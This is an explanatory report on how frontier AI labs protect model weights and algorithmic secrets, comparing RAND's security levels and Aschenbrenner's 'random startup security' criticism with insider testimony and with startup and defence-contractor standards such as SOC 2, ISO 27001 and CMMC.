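# Frontier AI lab security, ordinary startup security and the risk of model weight theft

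## What model weights are and who might steal them

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. Lab security largely means keeping the weights, and the know-how used to produce them, away from competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that security at American AI labs was not much better than "random startup security", although the labs held secrets that states would try to steal. How serious that charge is depends on what a thief could do with the weights and which thieves a lab must guard against.

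### From training to a file

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. The weights start out random. Training software feeds the network text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, chemistry, programming and whatever else helped with the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the model further so that it follows instructions, works through problems in steps and refuses dangerous requests.

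A model's weights embody everything its developer spent on data, research and computing time. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, gave this as a main reason for devoting its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them alone. Someone who copies the weights avoids the expense of reproducing the model from scratch. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

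The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the number of bits used to store each one. The leading American labs publish neither figure for their best models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes both. Its *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the usual word for the weights and a few related numbers) in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, before some overhead. At sixteen bits per weight, a common precision in training, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

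RAND likewise assumed that a frontier model would take up terabytes, and counted this as an advantage for the defender because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. The model's architecture, which is the design of the network before training sets the weights, lacks this protection because an engineer could memorize it.

### Where the copies have to be

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it requires the weights to be in the memory of the computers that serve users. A lab therefore cannot simply lock the weights away on an offline disk while the model is in use. A popular model has many copies of its weights, on machines that must stay connected to the internet around the clock.

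RAND distinguished five environments in which a lab has to protect a model. The weights are created in the training cluster. Researchers then work on the trained model in a research environment, for instance to fine-tune it (train it a little more for a particular purpose). The company's staff use it through an internal deployment. Customers reach it through a public interface, and in some cases a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. Bengio and colleagues point out that some developers train on their own computers while others use specialised providers. Using a provider complicates protection further, because the weights may never leave the provider's data centre.

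Each of these places needs guarding, because a thief needs only one copy. RAND points out that a lab with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its weights through an additional, less secure copy. Fortunately, most people who work with a model don't need to read the file itself. They need answers from the model or measurements of it, which a restricted interface can provide.

### What a thief gains and what a thief still needs

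Exfiltration is the copying of data out of an organisation's systems without permission. The owner keeps the original, so a lab may not notice for a long time.

An ordinary customer of a closed model sends requests to the company's servers and never has access to the weights. The company can limit the number of requests, log them, screen them for signs of misuse and close the account. None of these controls apply to someone who runs a stolen copy. A thief can also continue the model's training to undo the refusals that post-training built in. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of models that anyone can download, and expect stolen closed models to carry similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations. They add that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely. A thief could also use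 the copy to look for flaws in the model the lab is still serving to customers. People already use downloadable models to look for flaws in similar closed ones, and an exact copy would presumably work better.

RAND listed only two things a thief would need, besides the weights, to get these gains. The first is the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The second is computing power for inference, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That estimate covers generating text, but the thief first needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model. For Kimi K3, Notebookcheck suggests something like an Nvidia DGX B200, a server with 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory, which the weights alone would nearly fill. Such a server is expensive, but it is far less hardware than the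 tens of thousands of chips needed for training.

A thief would also need engineers, which RAND's list leaves out. Existing software can run Moonshot AI's model, but a closed lab's model may depend on in-house code that the thief did not get, and engineers would have to rewrite it.

How much computing power a thief needs depends on what they want to do with the model. A small team of weapons designers or hackers could do a good deal with a few servers. A government that wanted to use the model across its economy would need data centres. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from letting models compute for longer on each question, which adds to the computing power needed. So a thief who wants to use the model on a large scale avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it, and running it has probably become a bigger part of the total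 cost.

A stolen model also becomes outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, compares weights with the methods and design know-how behind them. The weights are "immediate, deployable capability", which the holder can run and adapt without doing any research. The know-how doesn't include a finished model, but a group with enough chips, data and talent can apply it to successive generations of models. It may therefore be more valuable than the weights to a state that wants to catch up and keep up. Only the weights are of much use to an actor that could never train a frontier model, although they can also reveal some of the methods used to create them.

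### No recall, and no secret to steal once the weights are public

A lab that discovers a theft can fix the weakness that allowed it, but it cannot recover the stolen copy or turn it off, and the copy works as well as the original. Developers who release models on purpose face a milder form of this problem. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a release down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but people who have already downloaded the files keep them, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. If a thief keeps the file private, there is no hosting site the lab can ask to remove it.

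RAND counted one or perhaps two irreversible leaks of models that were near the top of the field at the time, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are consistent if leaks don't count as thefts. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

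None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone can download them. RAND left such models out of its study. Publishing weights can make sense for a company. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving K3 away could spread it far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure and help it compete with American systems whose weights are private.

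Published models also limit what a theft is worth. If a good model is free, the thief gains only the difference between it and the closed one. Bengio and colleagues put that difference at less than a year of progress on prominent benchmarks. A year can still matter a great deal if the abilities are military or if the lab has not yet released the stolen model.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

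Bengio and colleagues describe the possible thieves as ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. Most of the worry is about states. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found a 150% surge in China-related hacking in 2024, and that recent Chinese operations have breached Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies. These cases are evidence of capability, but they don't show that anyone has tried to steal weights. Still, "a state might try" is too vague to plan with, since the defences that would stop a hobbyist are cheap, while those that might stop a major intelligence service could change how a whole company operates.

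RAND's report was an attempt to make the threat more exact. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts:

- eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies
- six government national security personnel who specialise in information security
- six prominent experts from the security industry
- four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations
- two specialists in insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or helps an outsider

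Nearly half of the interviewees came from the companies whose security was being assessed. They knew the systems best and also had a stake in the findings.

RAND's researchers compiled 38 routes to the weights from the interviews and the published literature. Experts scored the feasibility of each route from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, then revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops. Each score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only the most common defences. The scores are rough because most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND aimed for a "center of mass" of opinion instead of a strict average.

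RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The budgets below are upper limits for one operation.

| Pair | The attacking operation | Example attacker | A system at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | can likely thwart amateur attempts |
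| OC2, SL2 | One broadly capable person with their own tools, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | A criminal hacker group, or a disgruntled employee | can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
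| OC4, SL4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on one of its top priorities | could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by such institutions |

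The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, then tenfold again to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. OC3 includes both criminal gangs abroad and unhappy researchers inside the lab, who have little in common. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part.

The OC classes, including OC5, describe operations rather than states, and the same government can appear in more than one class. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but that only a handful of targets face OC5 operations. It cites an allegation that North Korea spends some $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which is less than the ceiling for one OC5 operation. Whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how high a priority its weights are for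 any of a few governments, and outsiders can only guess at that.

RAND defines each security level by an outcome, so a system meets SL3 if it would probably stop an OC3 attacker, however the lab manages it. RAND also lists measures for each level, which are its estimate of the minimum needed to produce that outcome. The researchers generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose matching attacker could feasibly use the route it blocks, and adjusted the lists in consultation with the experts. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes the lists as preliminary systems that "roughly achieve each level". RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A lab could implement the whole SL3 list and still lose its weights to an OC3 attacker, or it could stop that attacker by other means. A company that says it has reached a level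 may therefore mean either that it has implemented the list or that it has achieved the outcome.

The estimates are also much less certain at the higher security levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the details of SL3 and the fundamentals of the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

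## The "random startup security" criticism and what it claims

Aschenbrenner made his charge in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series he published soon after OpenAI fired him in 2024. He argued in the series that American labs could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any intellectual work, by about 2027. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would follow and determine who was militarily dominant. If that is right, a lab's secrets deserve at least as much protection as the blueprints of a stealth bomber, but he thought the labs were guarding them like ordinary commercial software.

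The chapter makes four claims:

- **Descriptive:** the labs have almost no background checks, internal barriers between teams or basic information security.
- **Comparative:** their security is not much better than a random startup's, and probably worse than that of "a random defense contractor making bolts".
- **Predictive:** within 12 to 24 months, key breakthroughs on the way to AGI will leak to the Chinese government.
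- **Prescriptive:** private companies can fix the obvious weaknesses themselves, but only government help can keep weights safe from a state that makes stealing them its top priority.

A reader can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. A lab could have very poor security and avoid theft by luck, or have excellent security by commercial standards and still lose its weights to a determined intelligence service.

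### Why he put know-how before weights

Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to protect both their weights and their algorithmic secrets, the methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. In 2024 he thought protecting the secrets was more urgent. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to create them. He worried instead about the weights of a future model that could do AI research, because a thief could put copies of it to work and erase the American lead.

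That model didn't exist yet, but he believed the labs were already inventing the methods to build it. He expected them to run short of training text and to get past this "data wall" with techniques such as synthetic data (training material that models generate) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who stole those techniques could use them in every later training run.

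He estimated that algorithmic progress improves training efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes roughly a third of the computing power a year later (10^0.5 is about 3.2). That compounds to a factor of 10 over two years and 100 over four, which matches his estimate that well-kept secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He guessed that American export controls on Nvidia chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, an increase that one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out.

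The calculation assumes that Chinese labs would not find the same methods on their own. If they would, stealing the methods is worth less. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese labs would fall years behind by default, because the leading labs had stopped publishing and academic research no longer contributed much. This assumption looks like the weakest part of the argument. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, even Harris and Harris (2025), who largely agree with him about lab security, credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with three conceptually simple techniques, all of which it published, that together made its training more than ten times as efficient.

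Secrets of this kind are also harder to guard than a file of several terabytes, because a researcher can explain one in a short conversation. Aschenbrenner still thought labs could protect them, since perhaps only dozens of people at a given lab need the details of a given breakthrough, and the lab could vet and monitor those people closely. He also wanted labs to start work at once on secure data centres to protect the weights, because these take years to design and build.

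### What insiders saw

Of his claims, Aschenbrenner was best placed to make the descriptive one. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, that the labs kept material on easily hacked online services, and that researchers talked too freely at San Francisco parties. He also said that people could look through the office windows.

He gives few sources for this. He had worked at OpenAI and presumably saw much of it himself, but his claims about other companies seem to rest largely on what people told him. For instance, he heard from friends the story that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper with job offers. The only documented theft from a lab he cites is an engineer's copying of AI code from Google, which American prosecutors described in an indictment. He also lists feats of espionage,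 such as hacking an iPhone with nothing but its phone number. These are good evidence of what intelligence agencies can do, but not of how well the labs defend themselves.

Aschenbrenner was also in a dispute with his former employer. According to his account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient", shared it with board members after a major security incident a few weeks later, and received a formal warning. OpenAI fired him months later, officially for leaking, but he says it told him the memo was a major reason. Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only one side of the story, and OpenAI later denied that the memo had led to his departure. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.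 An investor in AGI gains if people believe it is near, but it is less clear how he would gain if they believed the labs had poor security.

The best-documented incident is a hack of OpenAI in early 2023, which the New York Times uncovered. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated copy of the story, the intruder got into the company's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee forum, but didn't reach the systems that hold the models. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. It didn't tell the FBI either. Its executives saw no threat to national security because they thought the intruder was acting alone and knew of no ties to a foreign state. Aschenbrenner was worried about this kind of loss, in which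 an intruder takes know-how without taking the weights.

It may not be the incident he had in mind, though. CryptoSlate quotes OpenAI as replying that it had dealt with the hack, and told its board, before he joined the company. He says his incident happened after he had joined and written the memo. Both accounts can be right only if there were two incidents.

Other people from OpenAI have made similar complaints. In September 2024 Saunders (2024), a former employee, told a US Senate committee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is better evidence than anything in the essay, because Saunders made a specific claim about a system he had used, under his own name and in testimony to Congress. However, his claim was about what employees could do, and he did not say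 that anyone had done it. TechTarget reports that he extended the criticism to the whole industry, but he argued this from every lab's incentive to rush its products out, not from having seen the same flaws elsewhere.

The broadest support comes from Harris and Harris, who wrote their report for Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. Over 12 months, they interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, special forces operators and builders of data centres. Most of those quoted are anonymous, and the published version has many redactions. Many of the interviewees were also there to talk about power supplies, buildings or constitutional law, so the total number of interviews overstates the support for this criticism.

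Their most concrete account of a lab comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two flaws. One gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other, which the company's own testers had found and logged, would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. The researcher said management and the security team knew of the flaws and left them open for months. This account closely resembles Saunders's testimony and could concern the same flaws or even come from the same person, so we can't assume the two are independent.

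Harris and Harris had sources for the idea besides Aschenbrenner. In an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, lab insiders had already told them that executives were shutting down calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. Some insiders also said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Harris and Harris name no case of such theft, and no confirmed public case was known at the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

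An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. Matt Knight, then its head of security, told the New York Times that OpenAI had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT. Moomoo's *OpenAI unveils top 10 security measures after core security team disbanded* reproduces a more specific list of OpenAI's safety practices from the same year as these statements. The list includes need-to-know access to training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets, tests by internal and external hackers, and rewards for people who report flaws.

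If the list is accurate, "basically no" controls was an exaggeration. But a company can have a need-to-know rule and also a flaw that lets hundreds of engineers get around it, which is more or less what Saunders described. DailyAI's *OpenAI data breach* quotes Aschenbrenner's own complaint, from a podcast, that OpenAI called security its top priority but declined to make the trade-offs it required. By April 2025, several researchers were telling Harris and Harris that security at the labs had improved somewhat over the previous year, though not nearly enough to withstand an attack by a state.

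### Compared with what?

The phrase "random startup security" can mean two things. In one place Aschenbrenner writes that the labs aren't much better than a random startup, which disparages their security. In another he writes that "good security for a startup" is not close to good enough, a criticism that would apply even to a lab that did everything one could expect of a company its size. He never says what a typical startup does, and he gives no evidence about the bolt maker.

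Aschenbrenner's more useful comparisons are with companies that keep secrets well. He thought the labs could improve a great deal by copying secretive hedge funds, or by protecting their research as Google protects its customers' data. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their edge. Their example is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that secrets small enough to explain in a conversation are bound to leak. It doesn't show that such methods would stop a major intelligence service, and Aschenbrenner claimed only that they would help against "regular" economic espionage.

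The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, was the closest thing he had to an admission from a lab. It sets out five levels of protection for model weights and roughly matches the top four to RAND's security levels.

| Level | Google DeepMind's name for it | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | none given |
| 1 | Controlled access | SL3 |
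| 2 | Lockdown of unilateral access | SL3 to SL4 |
| 3 | High-trust developer environments | SL4 |
| 4 | Advanced protection | SL5 |

Level 0 consists of "industry standard" controls, such as multi-factor authentication and basic access limits. Aschenbrenner took "status quo" to mean that Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0, with "only the most banal and basic measures". Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, had read the phrase the same way a few weeks earlier, and was disappointed because he had assumed Google was already at level 2 or 3.

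The framework doesn't score Google's security, and a senior DeepMind employee qualified this reading in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post. He said the framework left out many of RAND's measures because Google already had them. He gave two examples from RAND's list for SL3, a programme against insider threats and advanced testing by simulated attackers, but added that he did not personally know the details. So "banal and basic" is probably unfair to Google as a whole. But it seems that in May 2024 the lab Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security had not finished restricting access to its raw weights.

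### Leaks by 2026, or already?

The forecast window, counted from June 2024, ran from June 2025 to June 2026. Aschenbrenner sometimes says flatly that "we will leak" the key breakthroughs, and sometimes that America "may well" supply them to China unless security improves. The second version is hard to prove wrong whatever happens, since the labs did make some improvements. Both versions are hard to check, because successful spies don't announce their thefts and a Chinese lab that uses an American method may have worked it out independently.

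He also thought leaks were already happening, and quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in support. Andreessen had compared lab security to Swiss cheese and said spies could simply bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. Andreessen's "own assumption" was that all the American labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night.

The context makes this much weaker. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports that in March 2024 Andreessen was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, about whether companies should publish their AI. Khosla had asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied by asking readers to assume, for discussion, that AI was like atomic technology in 1943, and then described how far the labs fell short of wartime secrecy. He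 then posted, "Of course every part of this is absurd."

Fortune (2024) also presented Andreessen as worried about espionage, so Aschenbrenner was not the only one to take the passage at face value. Andreessen may have meant the part about security. His follow-up objected that AI is mathematics, not a nuclear weapon, and that the government should not nationalise AI companies, but neither objection concerns the quality of the labs' security. Even so, he was stating an assumption and claimed no inside knowledge. A few days after suing OpenAI, Elon Musk also said that a state could easily steal its intellectual property.

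Harris and Harris reach nearly the same conclusion with better sources. They write that the Chinese government has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs, and cite a former defence official with long counterintelligence experience who thought the penetration was severe. They recommend assuming that China knows all the American labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its own leading companies, but say they have no specific information about which companies.

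This is still an inference from how much China wants the secrets, how capable its spies are and how weak the defences look. It seems a sensible assumption for someone planning a lab's security, who would rather be too pessimistic than too optimistic. It is much less useful for deciding whether the theft has happened, because a planner would assume it either way.

### Whether it takes a government

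Aschenbrenner thought the labs could resist ordinary economic espionage on their own if they accepted some cost and some loss of speed. He argued that they would need government help later, once China understood what AGI is worth and put billions of dollars and thousands of people into stealing it. A government can vet employees more intrusively than a company can, threaten them with prison for leaking, and draw on what its own intelligence agencies know about attacks.

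He relied on an unnamed security expert to gauge the size of the problem. The expert estimated that even after a crash programme by a private company, China would probably be able to steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". He did not explain how the expert arrived at this. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation like this, and they would presumably find a single-digit chance optimistic even for a government.

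The interviews by Harris and Harris give the claim somewhat more support. A security expert who often works with the labs told them that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres. A former state hacker said that AI companies had money and clever people, but not for this problem. The hacker thought a government could do it, but called it a "mega-project". But most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run an AI project well from day to day, and the report recommends leaving that to industry while officials oversee security.

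The government's own record is not reassuring either. Aschenbrenner concedes that it is imperfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. His argument therefore has to be that officials know more than companies about this kind of attacker, which is plausible, rather than that officials reliably keep secrets.

Some people who disagreed with Andreessen accepted this part of the case. Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, wrote that the government should provide cyber protection for all the most advanced AI and require companies to have it. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, was less worried. She told the New York Times in June 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else got hold of her company's latest technology, and that talk of its helping a bad actor later on was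 "really speculative". Aschenbrenner said much the same about GPT-4, but he thought the labs had to prepare years before the theft would matter.

*Ben Horowitz* (2026), published by Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, raises the more basic objection that secrecy was "always a delusion" because so many of the staff at Google and OpenAI are Chinese citizens, and argues that America would have done better to publish its models. The firm has long campaigned for open AI, so this conclusion suits it. The argument is also poor as it stands. The nationality of a lab's staff doesn't show that they leak, and if leaks are common, that may only mean that the labs haven't tried very hard to prevent them.

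## What startup security covers and where it stops

Testing Aschenbrenner's comparison requires a definition of startup security. RAND offers one in its scoring exercise, where it equated the average technology company with SL1. RAND assumed this and did not survey companies to check it. A startup with ten employees and no security staff might well fall short of SL1.

The definition is still specific enough to test the charge that a lab's security is not much better than a random startup's. "Random startup security" can mean SL1. "Good security for a startup", the other phrase in *Situational Awareness*, can mean roughly SL2, which RAND describes as the industry's fundamentals and latest best practices, applied everywhere without blind spots. If the charge is true, the lab should be at SL1 or a little above. The charge is false if the lab can reliably stop its own staff from taking the weights.

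### What an average company has

Most of SL1 comes with products that any company can buy. Employees reach all the company's services through one login system (single sign-on), which leaves attackers fewer login pages to try. For anything sensitive, they need a second proof of identity as well as a password, usually a code from a text message or an app. Each employee has their own device and account, with permissions that depend on a broad role such as engineering or human resources. The company runs a firewall and commercial antivirus software, and its IT staff install updates within two weeks, or a month for difficult ones. New employees get basic security training.

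The security team, which may be a single person, looks for flaws at least once a year and should be able to detect and recover from a simple breach. RAND advises companies at this level to use standard products, because tools they build themselves are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

A company at SL1 keeps its weights mainly with a cloud provider, whose data centres have guards and locks. The company encrypts the weights as best it can, limits access to the relevant groups of employees, and logs which account opened the weights and when. But SL1 does not prohibit copies elsewhere, and the company trusts its employees to keep sensitive data on company devices and networks.

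Ordinary startup security should stop hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack companies at random. RAND considers it insufficient "against all but the most trivial attackers". Such security may be reasonable for a company that sells scheduling software, since few people would spend much money or effort stealing its code.

### What a careful company adds

At SL2, the company keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops. It encrypts them with stronger keys and stores those keys in a dedicated management system, not in a file an intruder could read. To access the weights, an employee needs a hardware security key, a small device that proves who they are. The device won't work on a fake login page, which could capture a code sent by text message. The employee has to use the device again after about a minute.

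The company records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit, and it either prevents stray copies of the weights or regularly searches its network for them. It also does more of the ordinary security work, and does it faster. Employees' devices get security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21 days. The security team sends staff fake phishing emails to find out who falls for them, reviews suppliers' security, and has qualified people on call at all hours.

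This is the first level at which outsiders test the system. An accredited firm reviews it and tries to break in, and a bug bounty programme invites others to find and report flaws, usually for a reward. The company also reports severe breaches to law enforcement. OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion would fall short of this requirement, unless its executives were right that the breach was not severe.

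RAND's list also includes two measures specific to AI: adding hidden text before each user's prompt to limit what an attacker can make the model do, and training the model on examples of known attacks. RAND considers both less reliable than most of the other measures.

All this takes a good deal of work, but a competent security team with a normal budget can do it. RAND's experts thought that many organisations, including ones that do not train frontier models, had already put many of the measures at the lower levels in place.

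### The people who already have access

RAND excludes insiders from SL2's threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

The access rules show why. Only relevant employees may access the weights, but that includes the full development team. Researchers may copy the file to another server to work on it if the same protections apply there. Logs of who opened the file may deter some people from stealing it and help to convict others, but they can't recover a stolen copy.

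Outsiders can exploit the same gap. An intruder who takes over an engineer's computer may be able to do whatever the engineer can do, so even a lab whose employees are all trustworthy is at risk if each of them can read the model weights. RAND points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them.

William Saunders described to the Senate a flaw that let OpenAI's engineers get around its access controls. This would be a failure even at SL1, which calls for limiting access to the weights to relevant groups. But even if OpenAI had fixed the flaw and implemented everything at SL2, the development team could still have used their authorized access to take the weights.

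SL2 also depends heavily on employees following instructions. For instance, the company teaches them never to plug an untrusted USB device or cable into a work computer. RAND mentions a $180 cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and says very few people are careful about which cable they use. At SL3 the company disables the ports for unapproved devices, so security depends much less on employees remembering the training.

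### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certify

No one issues certificates for SL1 or SL2. Startups usually reassure large customers with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and both are easy to mistake for proof that a company is well protected against theft.

SOC 2 is a type of audit report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for companies that provide services to other organisations. The company describes its own system and chooses its own controls. An independent accountant then judges those controls against general criteria for security and, if the company wishes, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically three months to a year. The accountant tests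 this by interviewing staff and sampling records, for example to check whether the accounts of people who left the company were closed on time.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and chooses how to treat each risk. It then explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. A certification body audits the result and issues a three-year certificate, with smaller audits during that period.

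These audits have some value, because a Type 2 report means an outside auditor has checked that the company followed its stated security practices over a period of months. The usual controls also cover employees to some extent, through background checks and access limits.

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies an attacker the company must be able to stop. A company could conclude that it has no hope of keeping out a foreign intelligence service, formally accept that risk and still get its ISO certificate. The auditors do not try to steal anything, although companies often hire testers separately and show the auditors the results. A SOC 2 report on a lab's commercial service might also cover customers' prompts in detail but leave out the research cluster that holds an unreleased model. That may not matter to a customer worried about its own data, but anyone worried about the weights would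 need to check the report's scope before relying on it.

### The contractor making bolts

RAND mentions neither scheme in its summaries of the five security levels. For SL3, it refers instead to the rules for American defence contractors, which also apply to the bolt maker Aschenbrenner mentions.

The US government gives contractors sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings. NIST, the American standards agency, sets out how to protect this "controlled unclassified information" in SP 800-171. The Pentagon checks that contractors comply through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC has three levels, and the Pentagon currently enforces only the lower two. The third adds further requirements (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

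| CMMC level | What the contractor holds | Security requirements | Check in force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Self-assessment every three years, with a yearly affirmation |
| 3 | Controlled information that needs more protection | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | None, because the Pentagon has paused the scheme before this stage |

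None of this was in force when Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024. According to Purdue MEP, a Purdue University programme that advises manufacturers, the CMMC programme rule took effect in December 2024, and the rule that lets the Pentagon include it in contracts followed in November 2025. When Aschenbrenner wrote, contractors with controlled information already had to implement SP 800-171, but the Pentagon mostly relied on their own statements that they had done so.

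Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt from CMMC, so a firm that sells the Pentagon bolts from its ordinary catalogue may have no CMMC obligations. A firm that makes bolts to order but receives no controlled drawings needs Level 1, whose 15 requirements include identifying users, running antivirus software, escorting visitors and wiping old disks. Level 1 doesn't require multifactor login, which even SL1 does. An AI lab with weaker security than this would struggle to keep out amateurs.

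A firm that makes submarine bolts from controlled drawings is a much better comparison. It needs Level 2, whose 110 requirements include multifactor login, records of user activity, screening of people before they get access, and training to recognise insider threats. If Aschenbrenner was right that the labs lacked background checks, this contractor was ahead of them on screening, at least on paper. It also had to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, while OpenAI could lawfully keep its 2023 hack from the government.

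Even so, a contractor that meets all 110 requirements has not reached SL3. SP 800-171 is one of many items on RAND's list for that level, and RAND thinks a company already needs the requirements that overlap with SL1 or SL2 measures at those lower levels. The standard is meant to protect drawings and documents that employees have to open and read. It has no equivalent of SL3's rule that even authorised staff must work with the weights through an interface that makes them hard to copy. RAND expected CMMC Level 3 to be more useful, including against persistent attackers other than states, but the Pentagon never reached the stage of requiring it widely.

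Contractors' assessments of their own security can also be far from accurate. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had scored itself 104 on the Pentagon's scale for SP 800-171, which runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142. One case doesn't show how common this is.

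CMMC's second phase was supposed to deal with this by making many Level 2 contractors pass an assessment by an outside firm, starting on 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested it would drive many businesses out of defence work. The security requirements already applied to these businesses, so the second phase mainly added the outside check. The assessments were probably too expensive for some small firms, and some firms had probably not done the required security work and would have had to pay for it.

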